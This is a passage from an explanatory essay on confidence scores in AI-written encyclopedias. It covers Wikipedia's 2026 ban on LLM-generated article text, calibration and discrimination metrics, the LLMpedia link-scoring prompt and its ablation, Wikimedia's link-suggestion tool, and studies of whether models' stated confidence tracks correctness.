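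The new version of Wikipedia's guideline *Writing articles with large language models*, in effect since March 2026, prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing and accept some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia. Editors should be cautious even when copyediting, according to a passage of the guideline reproduced in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), because a model can go further than the editor intended and change a sentence so that its cited source no longer supports it. Shao and colleagues found the same error in STORM's paraphrases.

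The guideline's main reason is that generated text often violates Wikipedia's core policies, which require neutral writing, verifiable claims, and no original research. STORM's editors had complained about violations of the first two, and its unsupported connections between facts come close to original research. The other reason is the work that generated text creates for editors. Wikipedia's page on large language models describes an informal agreement that editors put real effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. A volunteer may need hours to check an article that a model can write in seconds. In the months before the vote, reports about generated text were overwhelming editors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

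Enforcement is difficult because some people naturally write like a language model. The English guideline warns about this, as heise online notes in *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. The German Wikipedia had adopted its own ban in February 2026, with almost two-thirds of participants in favor. The German ban explicitly allows AI for research and for finding errors. The English rule concerns article text, so it also seems to allow the help STORM's editors liked most, which was finding sources and planning an article that a person then writes.

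## What it means for a confidence score to track correctness

Checking a generated article would be quicker if the model marked the statements most likely to be wrong. A score on each link, as in `[[Everett, Massachusetts (0.95)]]`, might do this, depending on two properties. A score can have either property without the other.

Scores are well calibrated if they match how often the model is right. For example, about 80% of links scored 0.80 should be correct. Scores have good discrimination if correct links tend to score higher than incorrect ones.

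Weather forecasts show the difference between being calibrated and distinguishing rainy days from dry ones. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Another forecaster who says "2%" before every rainy day and "1%" before every dry one gives numbers that are far too low, but anyone who noticed the pattern would know which days to carry an umbrella.

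### An example with 200 links

Suppose a model scores 200 links and someone checks them all, counting a link as correct if the sentence around it is true. These numbers are invented:

| Score | Links | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 0.85 | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| All | 200 | 158 | 79% |

The model is overconfident at every level. The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the links into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share correct in each bin, and weights each gap by the number of links:

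ECE = sum over bins of (links in bin ÷ all links) × |share correct − average score|

ECE = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.09

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a different model scores 100 links at 0.90, of which 80 are correct, and 100 at 0.80, of which 90 are correct. With a separate bin for each score, the ECE is 0.10. With one bin for both, the average score and the share correct are both 0.85, so the ECE is zero, even though the links with the higher score are correct less often.

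The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct link and 0 for an incorrect one:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × sum of (score − outcome)²

A correct link scored 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum, while an incorrect one adds 0.9025. The sum for all 200 links is 32.7, which gives a Brier score of about 0.164, and lower is better. The Brier score is lowest on average when each confidence score equals the link's chance of being correct. If a link has a 70% chance of being correct, a score of 0.70 adds 0.21 to the sum on average, and a score of 0.95 adds about 0.27.

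AUROC measures discrimination alone. Pick one correct link and one incorrect link at random. AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. The example has 158 × 42 = 6,636 such pairs. The correct link scores higher in 3,468 of them, and the two tie in 2,020:

AUROC = (3,468 + 1,010) ÷ 6,636 ≈ 0.67

Now suppose the model puts 0.79 on every link instead. Since 79% of the links are correct, the scores are perfectly calibrated and the ECE falls to zero. But every pair of links is tied, so the scores can't help sort correct links from incorrect ones, and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

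The Brier score barely reflects the change, rising from 0.164 to 0.166, because it combines calibration with discrimination. It also depends heavily on accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and assigns 0.95 to every link gets an excellent score of 0.048, even though its confidence scores don't separate correct links from incorrect ones. Brier scores from tests of different difficulty are therefore hard to compare.

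The opposite case is a model that assigns 0.20 to every correct link and 0.10 to every incorrect one. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its ECE is very poor, at 0.65.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. After checking a large enough sample, someone could replace 0.95 with 0.90, 0.85 with 0.70, and 0.75 with 0.65. In the example, this lowers the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.154, but AUROC stays at 0.67 because the links are still in the same order. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) makes the same point about temperature scaling, a standard way to rescale a model's probabilities. Improving discrimination would require new information about which links are wrong.

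A study that reports only calibration error can therefore hide a large difference. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), three kinds of confidence score had nearly the same ECE, between 0.036 and 0.043. Yet scores based on agreement among repeated answers had more than twice the resolution of stated ones, meaning that accuracy differed much more between high and low scores. (The three sets of questions weren't identical, so some of the difference may come from the questions.)

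### What a cutoff costs

The obvious use for a confidence score is to drop links that fall below a cutoff. In this example, LLMpedia's cutoff of 0.75 would remove nothing. Keeping only links scored 0.90 or more raises the share that are correct from 79% to 90%. This discards 32 incorrect links, but also 68 correct ones, which is 43% of all the correct links the model wrote. No cutoff can raise the share above 90%, because ten of the incorrect links have the top score.

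In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated how many correct answers a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong would have to withhold to cut its error rate to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.71, it would withhold 52% of its correct answers, and with 0.85, about 28%. The loss fell below 5% only when AUROC reached 0.95.

The right cutoff depends on how much is lost when a correct item is discarded. Dropping a correct link from an encyclopedia's queue may do no harm, since another article will often link to the same subject, but deleting a correct sentence loses the information in it.

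### Where the number comes from

Researchers get confidence scores from language models in four main ways. Take the claim that Vannevar Bush was born in Searsport.

The model can write a number next to the claim, as it does with LLMpedia's link scores. This stated confidence adds a few words to the output and works with any model.

A program can also show the model its claim, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability that the model assigns to the word "True". *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes this method, often called P(True). It requires another call to the model and access to the probabilities it assigns to words. Without that access, the model has to write down its estimate, as in the experiments in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), and the result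 is another stated confidence.

The third way is to use the probabilities of the words in the original answer. The model computes these anyway, so they cost nothing extra. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but long answers then score low merely because they are long. Researchers often correct for this by taking a root:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

Here T is the number of words or word pieces. Three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 have a product of 0.65 and a score of 0.87. This correction for length doesn't help with paraphrases. "Searsport" and "the town of Searsport" split the probability between them, so each gets a lower probability than the claim they both express.

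Measuring agreement among repeated answers avoids that problem. The program asks several times where Bush was born and counts how often the answer is Searsport. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question. Where the wording varied, they had another model group answers with the same meaning. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the confidence. With three repeats, as in Meyer and colleagues' study, the score can take only four values.

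| Source of the score | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | Text only | A few words |
| P(True) | Word probabilities | One call per claim |
| Probabilities of the words written | Word probabilities | None |
| Agreement | Text only | One call per repeat |

Two of the four can't be used with many of the strongest commercial models, because providers withhold or limit word probabilities. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Anthropic's Claude has never returned word probabilities, and Google withdrew them starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI cut the number of alternatives it shows for each word from 20 to 5. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), a request for word probabilities from the model Astra returned an error.

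That leaves stated numbers and agreement between repeated answers. GPT-5-mini's LLMpedia articles average about 71 links, so asking ten times about each link would add roughly 700 calls per article, when writing the article takes only two. For an encyclopedia of a million articles, only the stated number requires few enough calls to be practical.

The four methods don't all measure the same thing, so the easiest one can't simply stand in for the others. Wagner and Abend (2025) illustrate this with a biased coin in *Express Your Doubts*. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a model has to predict the next toss. To be right as often as possible, the model should always say "heads". It then assigns the word a probability of 100%, although the prediction has only a 70% chance of being right.

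Suppose everything a model has learned about a person's birthplace favors Everett over Searsport by 60 to 40. The model does best by answering "Everett" every time. It would give the same answer in ten out of ten repeats, but a calibrated confidence score would still be 0.60.

Word probabilities also reflect what people bother to write. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention a banana's color when it is yellow. They conclude that asking the model for an explicit probability is the sound method in principle, but concede that models often report it badly.

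### The proof that calibrated models must hallucinate

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses "calibrated" in yet another sense. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated model must produce some false facts. The theorem isn't about scores attached to answers, so it doesn't imply that accurate confidence scores are impossible or that they lead to more errors.

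A model is calibrated if, at every level of probability, the statements it produces with that probability appear equally often in real text, on average. For example, statements that the model produces with a probability of one in a million each should also appear in real text one time in a million on average.

Kalai and Vempala explicitly chose to define calibration in terms of pieces of information, although summaries of their work, including the one by Meyer and colleagues, often describe it as calibration in predicting words. Kalai and Vempala point out that trigram models, an old type that predicts each word from the previous two, are calibrated word by word but mostly write gibberish.

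Their example of a fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. As with birthdays, a model can't work out which unseen ones are true. The argument then goes like this:

1. Some facts in new text won't have appeared in the training text. The share of training facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of how many. If half the lunches appear once, about half the lunches in new text will be new.
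2. A calibrated model must produce unseen statements about as often as real text does, so about half the lunches it describes must be new.
3. False lunches vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all the new lunches it describes will be false.

With n facts in the training text, the simplest version of the result holds with 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible false ones) − 7 ÷ √n

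For instance, if half of ten million training facts appear only once, each true fact has a million false alternatives, and the miscalibration is 0.02, then the hallucination rate for that kind of fact is at least about 48%.

The proof assumes that the training text is entirely true, that each document contains at most one fact, that there is no prompt, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The bound is striking because clean training text should make accuracy easier, but Kalai and Vempala concede that messier, real text might also lower the bound. The theorem does not imply errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in the titles of published books, which usually appear many times.

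Kalai and Vempala also show that their lower bound on the hallucination rate can't be much higher, by describing a crude calibrated model that hallucinates at about that rate. The model sometimes repeats a random fact from its training text and otherwise makes up a random new statement. It does nothing to signal which statements are made up, so the theorem's sense of "calibrated" is far from the everyday one.

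Calibration may not be the cause of the errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that within the same framework, a model that produces statements absent from its training text will very probably produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. Giving up calibration helps only if the model stays closer to its training text. Simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) are consistent with this. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved the hallucinations.

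The theorem does not apply to the confidence a model states. Asked for the birthday of an unknown person, a model could guess a date and score it 0.003, or about 1 in 365. The guess would almost always be wrong, but the score would be calibrated. The model could also decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues note in their later paper that a program which answers a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. Such a program is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, but that doesn't make it dishonest.

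So the mathematics allows a model to put a low score next to Searsport, but its initial training does little to encourage this. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why that training should make agreement among repeated answers well calibrated. Suppose that on some set of questions, 70% of a model's answers agree, but the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. Making that answer slightly less likely would improve the model's predictions of its training text, so training should close the gap. This reasoning applies to how often the model gives an answer, not to a score it writes afterward. The score is more text to predict, and the model learns mainly which numbers people tend to write in such places.

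## Confidence scores on links: what the number refers to and what it changed

LLMpedia has a version of its article prompt in which the model scores its own links. Saeed and Razniewski call it the "calibrated" prompt. The model has to write `[[Albert Einstein (0.97)]]` where the ordinary prompt asks for `[[Albert Einstein]]`, and links that score below 0.75 can't become articles. The headings, the link quotas and nearly everything else stay the same. The prompt explains the numbers in three bands:

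| Score | Meaning given in the prompt |
|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1.00 | Extremely confident |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | Confident |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | Plausible but uncertain |

The model writes the name before the score, so a low score can't make it choose a different town. A low score can only make the program drop the link, and the sentence stays in the article. If GPT-5-mini had given Searsport a score of 0.60, LLMpedia might have had no article on Searsport for a while, but its biography of Vannevar Bush would still have the wrong birthplace.

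The model gives a second score later, when it decides which linked names deserve articles. This score, from 0 to 1, is its confidence that the name refers to a particular thing and that the thing merits an article. Names that score below 0.75 fail. In the single-topic runs, the first and second scores also account for the connection to the topic, such as Ancient Babylon.

### From a link to a new subject

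Suppose an article links to `[[Oxford University]]`, and the encyclopedia already has an article called "University of Oxford". The link goes through three steps:

1. **Name normalization.** A program puts the name in lowercase and removes the punctuation, so that "John F. Kennedy" becomes "john f kennedy". It drops any name that the encyclopedia already has in this form. "oxford university" isn't identical to "university of oxford", so the link survives.
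2. **Filtering.** The model gets a list of the surviving names and the title of the article they came from, but not the article's text. Oxford is an organization that merits an article, so it passes.
3. **Merging of duplicates.** Another model turns each name into a list of numbers, with similar lists for names that mean similar things. If the new name is more than 0.90 similar to an existing one, the main model decides whether they are the same thing, using context from the article with the link. Here it should reject "Oxford University" as a duplicate.

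In GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia, "University of Oxford" absorbed 1,814 other names, more than any other subject.

Saeed and Razniewski say in one place that the program discards links that fail the first score's cutoff before the filtering step, and in another that it does so as part of that step. Either way, the program discards a link that scores 0.70 before it checks for duplicates.

These are the approximate counts for GPT-5-mini's main run, which used plain links without scores:

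| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Links in all articles | 70.2 million |
| Links that went into the filters | 12.5 million |
| After name normalization | 2.2 million |
| After filtering | 1.6 million |
| After merging of duplicates | 1.09 million |
| New subjects in the queue | 1.06 million |

The first and largest drop occurred because the run ended before the program had processed most of the links, not because of their quality. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, but the program processed the links from only 174,100 of them. New subjects therefore make up 1.5% of all the links, but about 8.5% of those that went through the filters. The small loss at the end occurs when two parts of the program, running in parallel, accept the same name at once, because only one copy can enter the queue.

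According to Saeed and Razniewski's paper on the public website, GPT-5-mini's page on the Association for Computational Linguistics had 129 links. Normalization reduced these to 14 and filtering reduced them to six, of which four became new subjects.

A rejected name can also come back. If another article links to it and gives it a high enough score, it goes through the steps again from the beginning. Suppose a name has a 30% chance of scoring above the cutoff each time an article mentions it. After five mentions, the chance that it has passed at least once is 83%:

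1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

So a cutoff on link scores would mostly exclude names that few articles mention. Some of those names will be made up, but many will belong to real villages and minor officials.

### Five things the number could mean

The prompt defines the score as the model's confidence that the linked entity belongs to the subject's "semantic neighborhood". The term roughly means the people, places and things closely connected with the subject, but the prompt doesn't specify how close they have to be.

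The example in the prompt doesn't help much because it gives Albert Einstein 0.97 without naming the subject of the article. The right score depends on which article contains the link, since Einstein is closely related to the theory of relativity but not to Northport, Maine. A model could easily take the example to mean that famous people get high scores.

Someone who reads `[[Albert Einstein (0.97)]]` without having seen the prompt would probably take the number to mean something else, perhaps that the sentence has a 97% chance of being true. There are at least five events it could refer to, and they come apart in sentences like these:

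- Vannevar Bush received his first degree from the `[[Massachusetts Institute of Technology]]`. (It was from Tufts.)
- Bush directed the `[[Medford Radio Research Laboratory]]`. (This laboratory is made up for the example, though Bush did work on radio in Medford, Massachusetts.)
- `[[Dresden]]` is a town in Lincoln County, Maine. (This is true, but assume that the encyclopedia's article called "Dresden" is about the German city.)

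| Event | MIT | Medford laboratory | Dresden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entity belongs to the subject's neighborhood | Yes | Only by its name | Yes |
| The entity exists | Yes | No | Yes |
| The sentence is true | No | No | Yes |
| The link leads to the right entity | Yes | No | No |
| The entity deserves an article | Yes | No | Yes |

Bush taught at MIT for many years, so a score of 0.97 would be a good answer to the question in the prompt, even though the score would be attached to a false statement about his education.

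The laboratory is harder to score. Strictly, its score should be near zero, because a laboratory that doesn't exist can't have been connected with Bush. But its name contains the right kind of words, and a model that has just invented it to fit the article is likely to give it a high score. The second score may not catch the error either, because the filter receives little more than the name, which looks like that of a real organization.

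In the Dresden example, the sentence is true and a high score would be right, but the link leads to the article on the Dresden in Saxony, which is the wrong one, because the normalization step treats two places with the same name as one.

Scoring links by relevance is reasonable when the purpose is to choose what to write about next. Following only closely connected links should keep an encyclopedia away from thin, generic subjects. Relevance and truth also sometimes coincide. If Bush had no connection with Searsport, an accurate relevance score for the town would have been low. But Saeed and Razniewski also present the cutoff as a way to trade coverage against factual accuracy. That would work only if low-scoring links tended to come with false statements, and a score can measure relevance well even if they don't.

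The definition also makes the scores hard to check. To find out whether links scored 0.85 are right 85% of the time, someone has to decide which ones are right, and two people could reasonably disagree about whether Harvard is in Bush's neighborhood. A stricter definition would solve this, such as counting an entity as a neighbor if Wikipedia's article on the subject links to it. Anyone could then check the scores, though they would still be scores for relevance.

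### A scale that starts at 0.75

The article prompt does not define any confidence score below 0.75, which is also the cutoff. A model that follows the prompt closely will never write a score such as 0.40, so the cutoff may remove very few links.

A scale with a lowest score of 0.75 can be calibrated only if every group of links with the same score is right at least 75% of the time. Suppose the score referred to the truth of the sentence, and 60% of the linked sentences about some obscure villages were true. Even if the model gave all those links the lowest score, it would overstate its accuracy by 15 percentage points. It could still rank the links by giving the doubtful ones 0.76 and the others 0.90, so the short scale harms discrimination less than calibration.

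The model could avoid the problem by leaving out every link it would have scored below 0.75, and the short scale makes sense if that is the intention. But the quota of 15 links makes this difficult on lesser-known subjects. A model with only eight good names has to either break the quota or add seven more links and score each at least 0.75.

The name "calibrated" describes what the prompt is meant to do. The prompt gives the model a list of which words go with which numbers, but Saeed and Razniewski don't report checking the numbers against anything.

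### What the scored prompt changed

An ablation, an experiment that switches parts of a system on and off, tested whether the scored prompt leads to more accurate articles. GPT-5-mini wrote articles under eight combinations of three settings: links were plain or scored, self-grounding was on or off, and the reasoning budget, which controls how much the model reasons before answering, was minimal or low. Each combination produced 5,000 articles, and the usual judge checked a random 500 of them against Wikipedia.

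| Self-grounding | Links | Reasoning | Precision | True rate | False rate | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Plain | Minimal | 94.7% | 89.5% | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| Off | Scored | Minimal | 94.5% | 89.7% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Off | Plain | Low | 90.7% | 84.6% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| Off | Scored | Low | 92.1% | 85.4% | 7.0% | 7.7% |
| On | Plain | Minimal | 96.2% | 93.0% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| On | Scored | Minimal | 96.3% | 93.7% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
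| On | Plain | Low | 93.9% | 89.3% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| On | Scored | Low | 95.3% | 92.2% | 4.3% | 3.6% |

With minimal reasoning, adding scores to the links barely changed precision, which went from 94.7% to 94.5% without self-grounding and from 96.2% to 96.3% with it. With the low reasoning budget, scores raised precision by 1.4 points both with and without self-grounding. That may be a real effect, but each row is based on at most 5,000 claims. Chance alone could produce gaps of about one point between rows if all the claims were independent, and larger gaps are possible because claims from the same article are not.

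It is also unclear how the scores could improve precision, since dropping a link doesn't remove the claim next to it. Having to score every name might make the model more selective about the names it includes. Or the cutoff might change which subjects get articles, and the new selection might be easier to write about. Saeed and Razniewski drew every sample with the same random seed, but the samples could still cover different subjects if the encyclopedia for each setting was built from its own links.

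Self-grounding, in which the model writes a fact sheet before the article, had a clearer effect. The sheet contains a summary, the subject's other names and a list of short facts. Self-grounding raised precision by 1.5 to 3.2 points and the true rate by 3.5 to 6.8 points. With scored links, it also cut the unverifiable rate by about half. The model may do better when it collects what it knows before writing polished paragraphs. It may also keep to well-known facts that Wikipedia is likely to mention, which would raise the true rate without correcting many errors.

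The facts on the sheet have confidence scores too, and the system flags any fact that scores below 0.75. These scores refer to something definite, because a fact such as a birthplace is either right or wrong, so they may have contributed more than the link scores. The ablation didn't test this, because it always switched on the fact sheet and its scores together.

More reasoning lowered the articles' precision in every pairing, by 1.0 to 4.0 points. Saeed and Razniewski suggest that the extra reasoning leads the model to add speculative detail. But they compared only two small reasoning budgets, so the result may not hold for a model that reasons at length.

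The main run used plain links, no self-grounding and minimal reasoning, so none of its million articles has link scores. Compared with the best combination, this setup lowered precision by 1.6 points and the true rate by 4.2 points. It was also simpler and avoided the cost of self-grounding, which adds about a third to the bill, or roughly $850 per million articles.

The same settings produced a false rate of 4.5% in the ablation and 1.2% in the main audit, and Saeed and Razniewski don't explain the difference. A likely reason is an apparent change in judging between the two versions of the paper, since the ablation figures were already in the first version. An encyclopedia of 5,000 articles that starts from Bush would consist mostly of subjects at hops 2 and 3, where the first version found false rates of 5.4% and 7.0%. The ablation's 4.5% is much closer to those rates than to the current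 version's 0.6% at hop 3. Easier subjects in the main audit can't explain the difference, because the ablation's small encyclopedias should have stayed closer to well-known subjects and had fewer errors. The ablation's rows are therefore probably comparable with one another but not with the current audit.

### How to test the scores

The ablation compares whole sets of articles, so it doesn't measure whether links scored 0.97 are right more often than links scored 0.78. The precision figures could have been the same even if GPT-5-mini had assigned its scores at random.

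In a direct test, the model could write articles on 1,000 subjects, scoring each link from 0 to 1 with no cutoff. A person with access to good sources would then check one link from each article, seeing the sentence but not the score. They would answer five separate questions, one for each event in the table of examples, because a single verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" could hide differences in what the scores predict. For example, the scores might predict well which entities are relevant but be useless for predicting which sentences are true.

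With 250 links in each of four score bands, the estimated share of correct links in each band would be accurate to within about six percentage points. Finding enough errors would be harder, because at the main audit's false rate, 1,000 random links would yield only about a dozen sentences that Wikipedia contradicts, too few to measure how well the scores separate true sentences from false ones. The sample should therefore favor obscure subjects or come from a model that makes more mistakes, such as Llama.

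The model's scores should also predict errors better than a simple alternative, the number of articles that link to each name, which a program can easily count. If the count predicts errors just as well, the scores add nothing.

To test whether the definition of the score affects the numbers the model writes, half the articles could use the existing definition and half a new one, such as the chance that the sentence around the link is true. If both versions produce the same numbers for the same kinds of names, the definition makes no difference, and the model is probably just writing numbers that look suitable.

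The second score would be easier to test, since the filter needs only a list of names. Someone could mix the names of 500 real but obscure laboratories with 500 similar-sounding invented names and see whether the real ones get higher scores.

### Wikimedia's "add a link" tool

Wikipedia already has a tool that assigns probabilities to links. *A Multilingual Entity Linking System for Wikipedia with a Machine-in-the-Loop Approach* (Gerlach, Miller and colleagues, 2021) describes how the tool finds links missing from existing articles and suggests them to new editors, who accept, reject or skip each one.

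The probabilities come from a small trained model, not from a language model writing down a number. The tool looks for words that editors have linked elsewhere on Wikipedia, along with the articles those links led to. The model then gives each pairing of words and article a probability, based on features such as how often the words have led to that article and how closely they match its title. It was trained on sentences that editors had already linked, with their links as the positive examples and other possible links as the negative ones. The number therefore refers to the probability that an editor would link these words to this article.

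Gerlach and colleagues don't plot calibration, but they report precision and recall (the share of the editors' links that the tool found) at a series of cutoffs. That is enough for a rough estimate. In English, the tool found 22.5% of the editors' links with a cutoff of 0.8, at a precision of 91.8%. With a cutoff of 0.9 it found 9.1%, at a precision of 95.4%. For suggestions between the two cutoffs, the share that matched the editors' links was:

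(22.5 − 9.1) ÷ (22.5 ÷ 0.918 − 9.1 ÷ 0.954) ≈ 0.90

The same calculation for the other bands gives this table:

| Tool's probability | Share that matched editors' links |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 67% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 76% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 84% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 90% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% |

The estimate is rough because a different cutoff can also change which of two overlapping phrases the tool links. But the share rises steadily with the probability, and the tool's probabilities are somewhat too low in the middle of the range. A strict cutoff removes many suggestions, as in the earlier example with 200 links. At a cutoff of 0.5, about 899,000 English articles would have at least five suggestions, but at 0.9 only about 6,200 would.

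The study also separated two of the events that a single link score can mix up, choosing words that should be linked and choosing the right article for them. When the tool was given the words to link, it picked the right article at least 94.8% of the time in all six languages tested. Deciding whether words should be linked was much harder. DBpedia Spotlight, a general program for matching names to Wikipedia articles, had a precision of 47% on the English sentences. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that it often identified the right article for words that editors wouldn't have linked.

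Before the tool was finished, reviewers in an early trial saw each suggested link with its score and commented on whether it should be a link. They also named a few links the program had missed. The trial is described on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public work log. For the 2021 study, one volunteer per language judged the suggestions for 60 articles. Approval ranged from 70% in Czech to 92% in Arabic, and was 78% in English. Some of the variation is probably personal taste, since each language had only one judge.

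The volunteers also caught a fault that the automatic test had missed. Vietnamese had one of the best results in that test, but its live suggestions were poor. *In-depth analysis of link-recommendation model*, on Wikimedia Phabricator, attributes this to a character encoding error in the live database. The test had used a separate copy of the data without the error.

For each language, Wikimedia then required a model to reach at least 75% precision and 20% recall in automatic tests before release (isarantopoulos, 2025, *FY2024-25 Q4 Goal*). Separate models met this standard in 289 languages, while one shared model would have met it in only 225. The same probability from the shared model would therefore have been less dependable in some languages than in others.

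The tool's task is easier than GPT-5-mini's. Editors have already written the text, and the articles it links to already exist, so it can't invent a laboratory. But its probabilities don't measure whether a sentence is true. If a Wikipedia article stated that Bush received his first degree from MIT, the tool could still recommend the link to MIT with high confidence.

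## Whether stated confidence tracks correctness in short answers

Wikimedia's tool learned its probabilities from links that editors had already made. A language model that writes 0.85 next to a name usually hasn't been trained this way, so researchers have to test whether its scores track correctness. Short answers are the easiest place to start, because each question has one answer and one score, and the answer can be checked against a key.

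### The first studies

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models from the AI company Anthropic with up to 52 billion parameters. They read probabilities off the model instead of asking it to write a number. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model was well calibrated. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, because the model chose that option too rarely. (Usman's open models later avoided "insufficient evidence" in much the same way.)

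For open questions, "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" used P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. Without examples in the prompt, this probability was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated. Calibration improved a lot with 20 worked examples. The model also judged an answer more accurately when the prompt included several of its other attempts at the same question.

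In a third experiment, researchers trained an extra output to predict, before the model answered, whether it would get the question right. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. On tasks the output hadn't been trained on, the AUROC ranged from 0.606 for completing stories to 0.928 for arithmetic, and calibration was often poor. So a large model carries information about which questions it can answer, but the experiment doesn't show that the model can express this information in words.

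Most people use chat models, whose further training tends to distort their word probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, therefore asked five chat models to state the probability that their answers were correct. They compared this with how often each model gave its most common answer in ten attempts, a substitute for word probabilities that the companies didn't provide. They also asked for four guesses with a probability for each, since people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. The table shows GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better.

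| Questions | Ten attempts | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| Science exams (SciQ) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

ChatGPT's error on trivia also fell by half, from 0.140 to 0.068. But the stated numbers weren't clearly better for deciding which answers to trust. On a measure of accuracy among the most confident answers, GPT-4's single stated guess did slightly worse than the ten attempts on trivia and slightly better on science.

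A month later, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from eight sets of questions, mostly on reasoning, law and ethics. Nearly all the stated scores were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, had an average ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.627. GPT-3 had an average ECE of 0.52 and an AUROC of 0.513, which is hardly better than chance.

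The two studies disagree less than they seem to. If a model states 90% or 95% confidence whatever the question, its calibration error mostly measures how hard the questions are. It will look well calibrated on trivia that it usually gets right and badly overconfident on questions about common misconceptions, which is the pattern in Tian and colleagues' table. In an extreme example from Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4 got 93.6% of a set of school mathematics problems right and gave every answer a score of 100%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.064, even though identical scores couldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

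In their tests, agreement among repeated answers tracked correctness better than a single stated confidence score. GPT-3.5's average AUROC rose from 0.564 with one stated score to 0.730 with agreement across five attempts, but it reached only 0.656 on professional law.

### Results from 2026

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 commercial models in July 2026 on 200 multiple-choice questions that they had kept private. There were 50 questions of each of four kinds: spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model stated a probability with its answer.

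Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random and always reporting 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated confidences were either around 25% or above 80%.

The study stresses that Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, at 82.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated. That contrast is weak, since their Brier scores are the same to three decimal places. The five models below the baseline are better evidence that a model can be accurate and still give poor confidence scores, because several of them were reasonably accurate.

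The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it helps to compare each result with that of a constant score. A model that was right 82.7% of the time and wrote 0.827 next to every answer would get:

0.827 × (1 − 0.827) ≈ 0.143

Gemini's Brier score of 0.103 is clearly better than a constant confidence would give, so its confidence scores helped separate right answers from wrong ones. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5% right, with a Brier score of 0.105. Stating 70.5% confidence for every answer would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer's confidence scores added more information than Gemini's.

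Some of the models' success may have come from recognizing the kind of question. They usually stated 25% confidence on the unknowable questions, which was somewhat too low, because they guessed right more than a quarter of the time. A question about a kiosk in Madrid clearly calls for a low score, but the question of where Vannevar Bush was born gives no sign that a model will get it wrong.

Larger models also did better than smaller ones from the same generation, so GPT-5-mini, the small model that wrote most of LLMpedia, may do worse than its larger counterparts. The newest models tested date from early 2026, and the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

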